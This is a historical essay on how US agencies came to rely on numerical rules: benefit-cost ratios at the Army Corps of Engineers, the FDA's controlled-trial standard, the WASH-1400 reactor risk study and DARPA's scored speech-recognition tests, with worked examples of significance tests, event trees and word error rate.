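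The agencies revised the Green Book in 1958, and in 1962 the Kennedy administration replaced the strict ratio test with broader aims. In guidelines printed as Senate Document 97, it directed planners to consider economic development, preservation and people's well-being. In 1973 a council of federal departments issued new standards that, according to the National Research Council, gave environmental quality the same standing as economic development, though the Congressional Research Service dates that change to a later revision. The Reagan administration replaced these standards in 1983 and made national economic development the sole objective, so planners normally had to recommend the design with the largest net benefit. Presidents sometimes relaxed the rule when it left out things that voters or their representatives cared about, so challenges did not always make it stricter.

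Much of the dispute was over the discount rate. Until 1968, planners used the interest rate printed on long-term government bonds, many of them issued when interest rates were low. The council then switched to the return investors were getting on those bonds at current prices, which raised the planning rate from 3.25 to 4.625 per cent. The change would have lowered the benefit-cost ratio for the $100 million dam from 1.35 to 1.07.

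The standards of October 1973 raised the discount rate to 6.875 per cent. Less than six months later Congress restored the earlier formula, and the rate dropped to 5.625 per cent. That change would have raised the benefit-cost ratio of a $100 million dam with benefits of $6.5 million a year from 0.91 to 1.08. Congress also limited changes in the rate to a quarter of a percentage point a year, which kept it below market rates throughout the 1980s.

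Some flaws in the method helped the builders, but one made long-lived projects look worse than they should have. The Corps estimated future benefits in constant prices, without inflation, but discounted them at a rate that included inflation.

### Whom the rule constrained

The Budget Bureau's refusals in the 1950s are the clearest evidence that the rule stopped projects. Later figures are harder to interpret. At the end of 2002, Congress had authorised 543 Corps construction projects, but the following year's budget included money for only 179 of them. The National Research Council explains that projects drop out because they are not justified, but also because they run into problems or lose local support. The rule may also have led engineers to abandon weak projects before anyone calculated a formal ratio, which would leave little trace in the records.

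A project's supporters could also try to change the rule. In February 1966 sixteen members of Congress wrote to President Johnson about the Corps's evolving standards for costs and benefits. The Eno Center for Transportation recounts that the White House wanted to let the new Secretary of Transportation rewrite the standards, and that this became a major problem for the bill creating his department. The final Act instead defined the main benefit of a waterway as the saving to shippers, at the freight rates in force at the time of the Corps's study, multiplied by the expected traffic. This was close to Navier's method, which Dupuit had criticised for crediting every user with the full saving.

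For projects whose benefits are mainly environmental, Congress went further and directed the Corps to assume that the benefits exceed the costs.

### The Upper Mississippi locks

The Corps's best-known dispute over an altered figure began with a study of locks on the Upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers. Most of the locks were 600 feet long, but a full tow of barges was nearly twice that length, so crews had to take it through in two parts. The Corps was considering building longer locks at a cost of about $1 billion. Donald Sweeney, an economist at its St Louis office, led the economic work from 1993.

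The Corps's usual method assumed that shippers would keep using the river until another route became cheaper. Sweeney's team built a model in which traffic fell gradually as barge costs rose, because a farmer might sell his corn to a local processor instead of sending it downriver for export. This was essentially Dupuit's correction to Navier, and it greatly reduced the estimated benefits. The team found that the longer locks would not be worth building for many years. The Corps removed Sweeney from his leading role in 1998.

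In February 2000 *The Washington Post* reported Sweeney's sworn statement alleging that senior officers had altered figures to justify construction, including the number in the model that determined how quickly traffic would leave the river. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, referred the case to the Pentagon. The Army's Inspector General largely supported Sweeney in a report made public that December. The investigation found that the district commander had ordered the economists to use a flawed value for the traffic number, that senior officers had pressed for a result that favoured building, and that there were strong signs of a wider bias in the Corps towards large construction projects.

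This did not prove Sweeney's original answer right. A National Research Council committee that reviewed the study in 2001 approved of the idea behind his model but thought its data and assumptions were too weak for a decision of this size. Congress authorised seven longer locks in 2007.

The test did constrain the officers, who changed the number because they could not build the locks without a favourable ratio. But they could meet the test by changing one obscure input. This was easier because few people outside the Corps knew enough to say what the input should be. The change came to light because one of the Corps's own economists had that knowledge.

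### The economists' case for a weaker rule

By the 1990s economists had taken over much of the method engineers had started, and some of the most prominent did not want officials to follow it mechanically. In 1996 Kenneth Arrow and ten colleagues published a defence of cost-benefit analysis, arguing that it makes the trade-offs in a policy visible and helps agencies set priorities. They wanted the government to require it for every major regulatory decision, but they called it "neither necessary nor sufficient for designing sensible public policy". They thought an agency head should be free to go ahead with a regulation whose expected costs far exceed its expected benefits, as long as she explains why. They recommended shared economic assumptions, published estimates of uncertainty, and review by experts inside and outside government.

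The National Research Council applied this argument to the Corps in 2004. It objected to requiring the Corps to treat the comparison of benefits with costs as a strict decision rule when recommending projects to Congress. A total does not show who gains and who loses, so a levee that protects expensive houses by flooding poor farmers could pass the test. The estimates may also be very uncertain, and Congress learns little from a ratio of 1.05 if the true figure could easily be 0.8. Some losses, such as a species that disappears with its habitat, may have no acceptable price.

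These are good objections, and they suit a profession that is confident of its own expertise. Arrow and his colleagues would replace some of the mechanical rule with trained reviewers' judgment, which is close to what Porter calls disciplinary objectivity. In the case of the locks, outside review would probably have helped, since specialists could have challenged the altered number. Letting officials depart from the result might not have helped, because officers who wanted to build could have accepted Sweeney's estimate and then argued that American farmers needed the locks anyway. That would have been more honest than changing the model, but it would have given Congress and the public much less to check.

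## Drug trials and reactor risk estimates, 1962 to 1986

At the Army Corps of Engineers, the officers who wanted to build the locks also calculated whether they were worth building. Two other American agencies had to convince the public that a technology was safe or did what its makers claimed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required drug companies to run controlled trials and could take medicines without them off the market. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both licensed and promoted nuclear power stations, paid for an estimate of how often reactor accidents would kill people. The courts upheld the FDA's standard, but the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), disowned the reactor study's summary less than four years after publishing it.

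### A law about whether drugs work

From 1938 a manufacturer had to satisfy the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. In December 1959 a Senate subcommittee led by Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry, mainly because of its prices. Several professors of medicine used the hearings to criticise how their profession judged drugs. *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (D. Del. 1970), a later ruling on drug law, cites Charles May, a professor of pediatrics, who said that doctors relying on their impressions had believed in leeches for hundreds of years. Louis Goodman, co-author of a standard pharmacology textbook, told the senators that "the individual practicing doctor cannot be the judge".

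Kefauver's bill gained momentum in the summer of 1962, when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, had left thousands of babies with severely malformed limbs. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the drug off the American market because she was not satisfied with the evidence of its safety. No one doubted that thalidomide worked as a sedative, so a requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped it. But the Senate bill already contained such a requirement, and the committee strengthened it after the scandal.

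The amendments that Congress passed in October required "substantial evidence" that a drug did what its label claimed. Congress defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug worked. The committee had considered requiring most experts' support instead, but rejected the idea because specialists often disagree about drugs. Whether a company could sell a drug therefore depended on having good trials rather than on whether most specialists favored it.

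### A trial with twelve patients

Suppose twelve patients have the same infection. If their doctor chose who got a promising new drug, she might pick the patients she thought most likely to benefit, and they might have recovered anyway. So she draws lots, which is called randomisation, to decide which six get the drug and which six get an inactive pill that looks the same. Five of the six on the drug recover, but only one on the inactive pill does.

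A significance test is a way of working out how often luck alone would produce such a result. If the drug does nothing, the same six patients would have recovered whichever pill they took, and the draw happened to put five of them in the drug group. There are 924 equally likely ways to pick six patients out of twelve. In 36 of these, exactly five of the recovering patients get the drug, and in one of them all six do. Luck would therefore produce a result at least this good in 37 draws out of 924, or 4.0 per cent. By convention, researchers usually call a result significant if this figure is below 5 per cent, so the drug passes. (This does not mean that there is a 4 per cent chance that the drug is useless, which also depends on how promising it was beforehand.)

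However, this calculation counts only the draws that favour the drug. Many statisticians would also count the equally lopsided draws that favour the inactive pill, which doubles the figure to 8.0 per cent, so the drug fails. A company that sees the results first can choose whichever calculation suits it. It could also measure ten signs of recovery and report the best. If the ten tests are independent, a useless drug has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one. A regulator who distrusts the company therefore wants it to commit to one outcome and one test before the trial starts.

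### Panalba and 23,000 physicians

The 1962 law also applied to older drugs. About 4,000 of the drugs the FDA had cleared since 1938 were still on sale, so the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them, and the academy appointed thirty panels of six physicians. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973) reports that the panels examined about 16,500 claims and found that 70 per cent lacked substantial evidence. They found only 434 drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. But they judged only about 7 per cent of the drugs ineffective, and gave most of the others verdicts such as "probably effective" or approved them for only some of their uses.

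One of the drugs that failed was Panalba, the Upjohn Company's combination of two antibiotics, which the FDA had approved in 1956. Thirty specialists unanimously concluded that the combination was ineffective, and one of its ingredients often caused rashes and liver trouble. *Upjohn Company v. Finch* (1970), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, describes the company's defence. Upjohn said that 23,000 physicians regularly prescribed its Panalba products and that patients had taken more than 750 million doses. It submitted 54 documents, but the FDA found only three partly controlled studies among them. The company wanted a full hearing at which it could cross-examine the specialists.

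By then, the FDA was under pressure from both sides. In May 1969 two congressional committees asked its commissioner, Herbert Ley, what he was doing about drugs like Panalba. In July a federal judge in Michigan stopped him from enforcing a ban until he had dealt with Upjohn's objections. The Delaware court called this one of two setbacks that apparently led the FDA to write a detailed rule. On 19 September Ley published his final order against Panalba and a regulation that set out for the first time what a well-controlled investigation had to include. Unlike later companies, Upjohn learned the detailed requirements only when the FDA ruled against its drug.

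The regulation allowed the FDA to refuse a hearing to any company that could not cite a suitable trial. Hearings on all of the roughly 11,500 unsupported claims would have taken about 46 years at a rate of one claim per working day. The regulation also protected the specialists. A hearing on Panalba would have been about whether thirty physicians were right about the drug, and Upjohn's lawyers could have questioned each of them. Under the rule, the FDA only had to establish that the company had no adequate trial, and Ley argued that cross-examination could not change what the studies were.

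The Sixth Circuit upheld the ban in February 1970, holding that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors were not substantial evidence on their own. It quoted a remark about numbers of doctors by Austin Bradford Hill, the British statistician who had helped establish the randomised trial: in therapeutics "there is no magical safety in numbers".

The Delaware court had meanwhile struck down the regulation because the FDA had not let anyone comment on it. The FDA reissued it in May 1970, and this time the court upheld it. The drug makers' association seemed to accept that the criteria were scientifically sound for new drugs, and objected mainly to applying them to old ones.

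The Supreme Court settled the matter in 1973, in a case about Lutrexin, a drug for premature labour and menstrual pain. Its maker, Hynson, had supported it with references to the medical literature, an unpublished study and a sample letter from a satisfied user. The Court upheld the regulation and said that Congress had regarded physicians' beliefs as "treacherous", however sincerely they held them. Even a consensus of experts would count only if it rested on controlled investigations. But a majority of the justices ruled that Hynson's later submissions were good enough to earn it a hearing.

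The regulation was less mechanical than the Corps's benefit-cost ratio. It required a written plan, a comparison group and steps to reduce bias, but not randomisation or a specific significance level. For a disease with a predictable course, such as childhood leukaemia at the time, a company could compare its patients with earlier patients. An FDA official could also waive any of the criteria for a particular study.

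In a footnote, the Supreme Court gave the FDA a reason to write more precise requirements. The FDA could refuse a hearing to a company whose study had no summary of its statistical methods, because an official can see at once whether a study includes one. But deciding whether a study's patients were "suitable" takes judgment, so a company that the FDA faulted on this point might still be entitled to a hearing. With more precise requirements, the FDA would less often have to defend its judgment against a company's lawyers.

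### Reformers inside medicine

Porter describes medicine as a weak discipline that accepted statistical rules under pressure from regulators. Two other historians give more credit to people who wanted the trials for their own reasons. Harry Marks, in *The Progress of Experiment* (1997), follows academic physicians and pharmacologists whom he calls therapeutic reformers. They had been trying since the early twentieth century to make doctors rely on science instead of advertising. The American Medical Association set up a council in 1905 to check drug companies' claims, decades before the government required proof that a drug worked.

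Daniel Carpenter, in *Reputation and Power* (2010), puts more weight on the FDA's own staff. Its medical officers were already considering effectiveness in the 1950s, partly because nobody can decide whether a drug's risks are acceptable without knowing what good it does. In his account, the 1962 law confirmed and extended work the agency had already begun. Carpenter also portrays the FDA as a powerful agency that protected its reputation with scientists, companies and Congress, so it seems quite different from Porter's weak experts.

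The Kefauver hearings support Marks, since May and Goodman were asking for controlled trials before thalidomide became a scandal. They expressed a lot of distrust of drug companies and ordinary practitioners, but they were professors, so the "outsiders" in this case were partly insiders. They also had a good scientific argument.

Porter's account better explains the timing of the written rule. The FDA used the phrase "adequate and well-controlled investigations" for seven years before publishing a detailed definition, and did so only after Congress had questioned the agency and judges had blocked it. Reformers and FDA scientists probably explain why the standard was a controlled trial, while the fights in Congress and the courts explain why the agency wrote down what such a trial had to contain.

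### Multiplying along an event tree

Nuclear engineers could not run a comparable trial. By 1975, American power reactors cooled by ordinary water had operated for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a core melting. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) started a study of the risk, partly to help Congress decide whether to extend a law limiting the industry's liability for accidents. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's blog, some AEC officials wanted to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a difficult debate inside the AEC about whether to go ahead, after decades of frustrated attempts to calculate the chance of an accident.

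Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its report number, WASH-1400. The study cost about $4 million. Rasmussen's team calculated the probability of an accident from the rates of failures common enough to count, such as faulty valves. An event tree begins with one failure and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. The probability of any path is the product of the probabilities along it. The table shows one path, with invented figures.

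| Step | Chance at this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A large cooling pipe breaks | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Both emergency pumps fail and the core melts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million a year |
| The containment building fails early and releases radioactivity | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million a year |

The second figure would come from a fault tree, which starts from the failure of a whole system and works back to the parts and human errors that could cause it. If each of two pumps fails one time in 100, and the failures are independent, both will fail together one time in 10,000.

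The team added up the probabilities of the paths that ended in a melted core and got 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one melt in 200 years for the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. It then combined the possible releases with records of weather and population. It estimated that most melts would kill nobody, and that the chance of an accident at any of the 100 reactors killing 1,000 people or more was about one in a million a year. The summary compared this to the chance of a meteorite hitting a populated area. The team put the uncertainty in the probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

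The summary's graphs counted only deaths soon after an accident. A later section estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would also cause about 170 cancers a year, with most cases spread over a few decades. The total could easily reach thousands. The team explained that it had no figures on the long-term effects of other kinds of accident, but a reader who looked only at the graphs would not have seen the reactor cancers.

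### What the Lewis review found

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear power, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings over the study, especially its summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at Santa Barbara. Its seven members included a scientist from the electricity companies' research institute and Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised event trees and fault trees as the best available tools where there were enough data. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that it had greatly understated the uncertainty.

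Their reasons were thin data, doubtful statistics and the difficulty of estimating failures with a common cause. To see the effect of a common cause in the invented example, suppose that one time in 1,000 a maintenance crew has left the valves to both pumps shut. The chance that both pumps fail rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900, and the chance of a release rises from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 9 million. An estimate that overlooked this mistake would be too low by a factor of about eleven, more than twice the factor of five that the summary allowed.

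In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the study's findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were. Some of the study's defenders thought he had gone too far. *WASH-1400* (1981), in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, cites a report from the electricity companies' institute which accepted that the study might have understated its uncertainty, though not necessarily by much. But Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, which defended the study against the charge of optimism, judged that its risk estimate was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. If that is right, the reactors were safer than the summary claimed, but the risk was much less certain than the study's error bars indicated.

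In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It still wanted its staff to make more use of the study's methods. On 5 March Stephen Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer, sent this statement to the appeal board in a Kansas licensing case, along with a survey of how the staff had used the study. According to the survey, the staff had mentioned the study many times, but it had played a substantial part in only a few licensing matters, and only three uses needed reconsidering.

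### Three Mile Island and the safety goals

Twenty-three days later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Workers had also left the valves on the backup feedwater lines shut after a test two days earlier, the kind of common cause Lewis's group had worried about. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity escaped.

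Both sides could claim some support from the accident. American reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. If the chance of a melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of seeing one by then was only about 2 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if it was 1 in 2,000. But a single accident is weak evidence, and the reactor came from a different manufacturer than the two plants that Rasmussen's team had analysed in detail. The team had also said that a typical melt would kill nobody. The American Nuclear Society credits the study with identifying the main weaknesses that led to the accident, which suggests that the event trees were useful for finding weak points even if the final risk estimate was unreliable.

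After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission promised to say how safe reactors needed to be. In August 1986, after several drafts and a trial period, it adopted two numerical goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. Americans' risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal allowed 5 in 10 million a year. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer caused by the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes, or about 2 in a million a year.

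These goals were not licence conditions, so a plant that missed them did not have to close, and meeting them did not exempt a plant from the NRC's engineering rules. The NRC says it still combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgment. The simplest version of Porter's claim does not fit this case, because the NRC had faced years of criticism and still adopted numerical goals that preserved its discretion. It probably did so because the risk estimates were uncertain. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, a strict limit would have closed some plants and spared others largely because of the assumptions their engineers had chosen. The NRC may also have had less need of another strict rule, since it already had many.

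### Why the drug trials held up better

Drug companies paid for the trials of their own products, and the AEC paid for a study of an industry it promoted, so neither number came from a neutral party. But a drug company had to submit its trial results to an agency that gained nothing from the drug's sales. The reactor study had no disinterested reviewer until Udall complained. Lewis's group then found that the study team had evaded some valid criticisms.

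The reactor study was more open than the drug trials but harder to check. The NRC published the whole study and sold copies, but Lewis's group found it so unclear that even experts had trouble following its reasoning. Most of the data that companies gave the FDA remained confidential, but the agency's reviewers could look up what had happened to the patients in an application of about 30 volumes, a stack ten to twelve feet high. The FDA could also refuse permission to sell a drug if the trial failed, whereas nobody was responsible for refusing to license a reactor if the estimated risk was 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 20,000.

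The most important difference was how quickly experience could correct the number. A second group of patients can show within months that a drug doesn't work. The 200 reactor-years without a melt in 1975 said very little about the study's estimate. If the true chance had been 1 in 2,000, ten times worse than the study's figure, there would still have been a 90 per cent chance of a perfect record. Even at 1 in 200, the chance would have been 37 per cent. (AI companies that set thresholds for catastrophic harm have the same shortage of events to count.)

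Drug trials can miss rare harms. If 1,000 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3,000 cases among a million users. In February 1970, just before the Sixth Circuit announced its decision, the FDA told the court that Panalba had probably killed a patient by destroying white blood cells. Upjohn blamed another company's drug. The judges said they had "neither the capacity nor the inclination" to decide which was right.

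## How machine translation and speech recognition came to be scored, 1966 to 2000

The Food and Drug Administration could keep a drug off the market until its maker produced a proper trial. No law stopped anyone from building machine translation or speech recognition systems, but most American researchers in these fields depended on a few government agencies for money. Those agencies lost faith in the researchers during the 1960s and 1970s. When steady funding returned in the 1980s, it came with regular tests on shared data, which are still the main way AI researchers compare their systems.

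### A decade of translated Russian

In January 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian into readable English sentences such as "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine." They had built it to handle a small set of simple sentences. The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation went on to pay for about ten years of research, then wanted advice on whether to continue. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. Its chairman was John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor.

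ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) included four newer programs' translations of a Russian article on space biology. One program listed "onion/bow" among the plants in an experiment, because Russian has a single word for both. Another translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets".

The committee also had measurements from a study using physics texts. People who read raw machine output were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than people who read a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. The Air Force employed editors to correct the output, which raised the cost to $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $33 for outside translators. The average document took 109 days. There was also no shortage of translators, as about 500 had registered for work with the federal employment service in Washington, which had no full-time vacancies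 for them. ALPAC concluded that useful machine translation did not exist and that nobody could predict when it would.

Some of the committee's criticism was unfair. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, points out that the committee compared the four samples unfavourably with the 1954 sentences, although the newer programs were translating ordinary scientific prose that nobody had prepared for them. Two of the four programs were still experimental. He also doubts the committee's figure of $20 million for government spending on the field, which included the committee's own costs and probably a lot of computer equipment. He thinks $12–13 million is more accurate. But he agrees that the translations were poor. Two committee members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned, so some of the distrust came from people who understood the work.

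ALPAC complained that the government had "no reliable way to measure the quality of translation". One of its members, the psychologist John Carroll, ran an experiment in rating translations, and the committee listed practical methods of evaluation first among the translation work it recommended supporting. But it wanted "people who are competent to judge modern linguistic work" to assess proposals for basic research in linguistics on their scientific worth. In Porter's terms, it recommended something close to mechanical objectivity for translation and disciplinary objectivity for linguistics.

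By 1967, only a few American institutions still had machine translation projects, according to Nelson (1967) in *Science*. ALPAC was not solely responsible for this. Georgetown's main project had received no government money since 1963, and the University of Texas continued its work until 1975.

### Pierce's letter

Pierce turned to speech recognition in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared the field's appeal to that of schemes to turn water into gasoline, and wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." He thought the glamour blinded the researchers as much as the people who funded them. The linguist Mark Liberman quotes the letter at length in *Fred Jelinek*, his 2010 obituary of the IBM engineer.

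Pierce's more specific complaint was that nobody learned anything from the work, which he called "an experience, not an experiment". In his account, a researcher becomes convinced that he can solve the whole problem and builds an elaborate system that does very little or "flops in an obscure way". Nobody can then tell which part failed, or whether the next researcher should keep any of it.

Pierce believed that a machine able to take dictation from anyone would need a native speaker's knowledge of the language, and Liberman takes him to mean that engineers should wait for the science. A funder who followed Pierce's advice would have paid for phonetics and linguistics. Pierce did not ask for scored tests; other people introduced them in response to his complaint.

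Liberman thinks that Pierce's letter did even more damage than ALPAC's report, and that most American companies and universities retreated to small problems, such as recognising single words from one speaker. But in 1971, only two years after the letter, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) started a large programme on continuous speech. Pierce evidently had less influence on funders by then than Liberman's account suggests.

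### A target that settled nothing

ARPA's programme had a numerical target from the start. KubeDojo's *Chapter 32*, an online account of the programme, lists the specifications that a study group adopted in May 1971. By 1976 a system was to understand sentences that used a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and an artificial grammar, spoken in a quiet room by cooperative people with a General American accent. Its "semantic error" was to be less than 10 per cent, where a misheard word counted only if it would make the computer do the wrong thing.

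Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to meeting ARPA's specifications. It had a vocabulary of just over 1,000 words, and its developers reported that it misunderstood only about 5 per cent of the test sentences. ARPA nevertheless declined to pay for the next stage the researchers wanted. Critics objected that Harpy did well because its grammar allowed so few sentences. Its defenders could answer that the specifications had asked for an artificial grammar and had not limited how restrictive it could be.

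Frederick Jelinek, who ran IBM's speech group, attended ARPA's meetings but did not compete. In his 2009 talk *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, he put the claim that the programme "met its goals" in quotation marks. He also objected to its participants' use of the branching factor, the average number of words that can come next, to measure the difficulty of a grammar. Suppose that a grammar alternates between places where only one word can follow and places where any of 19 can, all equally likely. Its branching factor is 10, but each pair of words has only 19 possibilities. A system that faced about 4.4 choices at every word would have the same number, since 4.4 squared is about 19.

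Jelinek's group called this corrected figure perplexity. It equals 2^H, where H is the entropy, or average uncertainty, per word in bits. By this measure, the grammar in the example is less than half as hard as its branching factor suggests.

Jelinek was running a rival project, so his account is not neutral. He illustrates ARPA's grammar with sentences about warships from Resource Management, a collection from DARPA's later programme, so the very low perplexity he gives for the grammar probably doesn't apply to Harpy's task. His general point about branching factors still holds.

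ARPA had set a numerical target five years in advance, but this did not end the argument. The target limited how many mistakes a system could make. However, each team worked on its own subject matter and reported on its own system, so the researchers had considerable influence over how hard the test would be.

### Wayne's examinations

DARPA largely stopped funding speech recognition after 1976. It was funding some speech work again by about 1984, as part of a much larger computing programme, but historians usually date the revival to 1986, when the programme manager Charles Wayne started a new effort organised around tests. Researchers came to call his approach the common task method.

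A typical test began with a collection of recorded speech and careful written transcripts. Every team received the same part of it to build its system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, held back another part. On the test date, it gave the teams the unseen recordings without the transcripts. The teams ran their systems and returned the output, which NIST scored with the same program for every team. Afterwards the teams met to compare results. They also had to explain their methods to DARPA and to each other, as Liberman stressed in the Linguistic Data Consortium slides *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018). This requirement addressed Pierce's complaint that nobody learned anything from a failed system.

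Liberman writes that DARPA's main motive at first seems to have been to persuade sceptics that the programme would avoid glamour and deceit. In the abstract of a talk, published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), he said more bluntly that the method began "as an attempt to ensure against fraud". Orr and Kang agree in *AI as a Sport* (2024), a history of AI benchmarks that draws on Porter, arguing that funders no longer had to rely on engineers' accounts to find out whether the research was on track.

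The evidence for this motive comes mostly from people looking back. Liberman took part in the programme and directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes much of the data for such tests. Wayne's 1991 *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* emphasised "objective performance evaluation" but did not present it as a reply to anyone's doubts, though he may not have wanted to mention them. His position also differed from that of Porter's engineers and accountants. He was an outsider to the researchers he tested, but he had to defend the programme to others in government who doubted the whole field.

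### Who was in the recordings

DARPA's 1986 programme paid for TIMIT, one of the oldest speech collections still in use, named after Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021), 630 people each read ten sentences aloud, producing about five hours of speech. Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments. Seventy per cent were men, and only 26, or 4 per cent, were Black.

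An average score can hide a high error rate for a group this small. If a system got 5 per cent of words wrong for everyone else but 30 per cent wrong for Black speakers, its overall error rate on a test with this mix of speakers would be only about 6 per cent.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) sets out conditions under which a test score is a good estimate of how a system would do on new examples. The developers must not have used the test examples to build the system, the examples must come from the same population as the new ones, and there must be enough of them. NIST met the first condition by hiding its test recordings from developers. But the speakers were Texas Instruments employees, who did not represent the country, and NIST, though neutral, could not correct for this by scoring more carefully.

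### Counting the wrong words

The standard score for speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

The reference is a person's transcript of what the speaker said. Suppose the speaker says "list the cruisers in the Persian Sea", and the system produces "list cruisers in a Persian Sea today".

| Reference | list | the | cruisers | in | the | Persian | Sea | – |
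|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | list | – | cruisers | in | a | Persian | Sea | today |
| Error | | deletion | | | substitution | | | insertion |

The system made three errors against a reference of seven words, so its word error rate is 3/7, or 43 per cent. A scoring program aligns the two sentences in whatever way gives the fewest errors, so nobody has to decide which output word corresponds to which reference word. Because insertions count as errors, a system that adds enough extra words can score above 100 per cent.

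The calculation gives every word the same weight. If the system had produced "list the cruisers in the Bering Sea", one substitution would have given it an error rate of 14 per cent, but the user would have received a list of the wrong ships. The version with a 43 per cent error rate would probably have retrieved the right ones. ARPA's semantic error of the 1970s was closer to what a user cares about, but somebody had to decide what counted as a wrong action, which left more room for dispute. With the word error rate, a researcher and an official who do not trust each other can run the same program and get the same answer. Preparing the transcript still requires some judgment, such as whether "um" is a word, and NIST had to write rules for this.

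### Harder tasks and falling error rates

DARPA made the tasks harder as systems improved. For the Resource Management test, people read aloud commands about ships. For the Air Travel Information System (ATIS) test, people made up questions as they spoke to what seemed to be a computer, which a hidden person was helping to run. Switchboard consisted of telephone conversations between strangers. The table gives approximate error rates for the best systems in NIST's tests.

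| Task | Type of speech | Best word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Management | Read commands, about 1,000 words | About 4% by 1991 |
| ATIS | Spontaneous questions about flights | About 3% by the end of 1993 |
| Switchboard | Telephone conversations | Over 40% in the mid-1990s, about 19% in 2000 |

The score can be used to compare systems on one task, but it is a poor measure of progress from one task to the next. A reader who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that speech recognition had got worse. One advantage of moving to harder tasks was that teams had less time to tailor their systems to one kind of recording. In 1991 Wayne was already planning to replace Resource Management with a harder task.

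Small differences between systems' scores could also be due to chance. If a system gets 5 per cent of 2,500 test words wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be from 4.1 to 5.9 per cent, and the range is wider in practice because errors tend to cluster in the same sentences. NIST therefore ran significance tests on the differences.

Liberman argues that the tests were useful for reasons that had little to do with reassuring sceptics. They made it easier for new groups to enter the field by giving them a well-defined problem and the data to work on it. In 1991 DARPA was funding ten groups in its spoken-language programme, and AT&T took part in the tests without being one of them. The tests also let small improvements accumulate. A technique that removes one error in twenty reduces an error rate from 20 to 19 per cent, which nobody would notice in a demonstration. But ten such improvements,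 each removing a twentieth of the remaining errors, would bring the rate down to 12 per cent.

Scored tests were one of several reasons for progress. A preview of Liberman and Wayne's later history of the field, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), also mentions much larger collections of data and rapidly growing computing power. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because there was no comparable programme without tests. Still, the scores helped researchers find out which uses of the extra data and computing power worked.

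### "Hugging the shore"

Many researchers disliked the tests at first. Liberman recalls complaints that frequent evaluation made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten. This fits Porter's expectation that experts accept strict numerical rules reluctantly. But according to Orr and Kang, researchers were soon testing their own systems every hour on data they had set aside, and some groups joined the evaluations without DARPA money.

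By 1992 some of the strongest criticism came from government officials. Wayne's *Session 14* summarised a panel discussion at the end of a DARPA workshop that year. John Prange of the National Security Agency worried that so many groups were using variations of the same technique, the hidden Markov model, and that evaluation might be pushing research towards whatever was easy to evaluate. Tim Anderson, from an Air Force laboratory, thought the annual tests kept researchers from leaving hidden Markov models. Susan Chipman of the Office of Naval Research was concerned about "brute force statistics without good theory". When she tried the demonstration systems, their failures struck her more than their successes.

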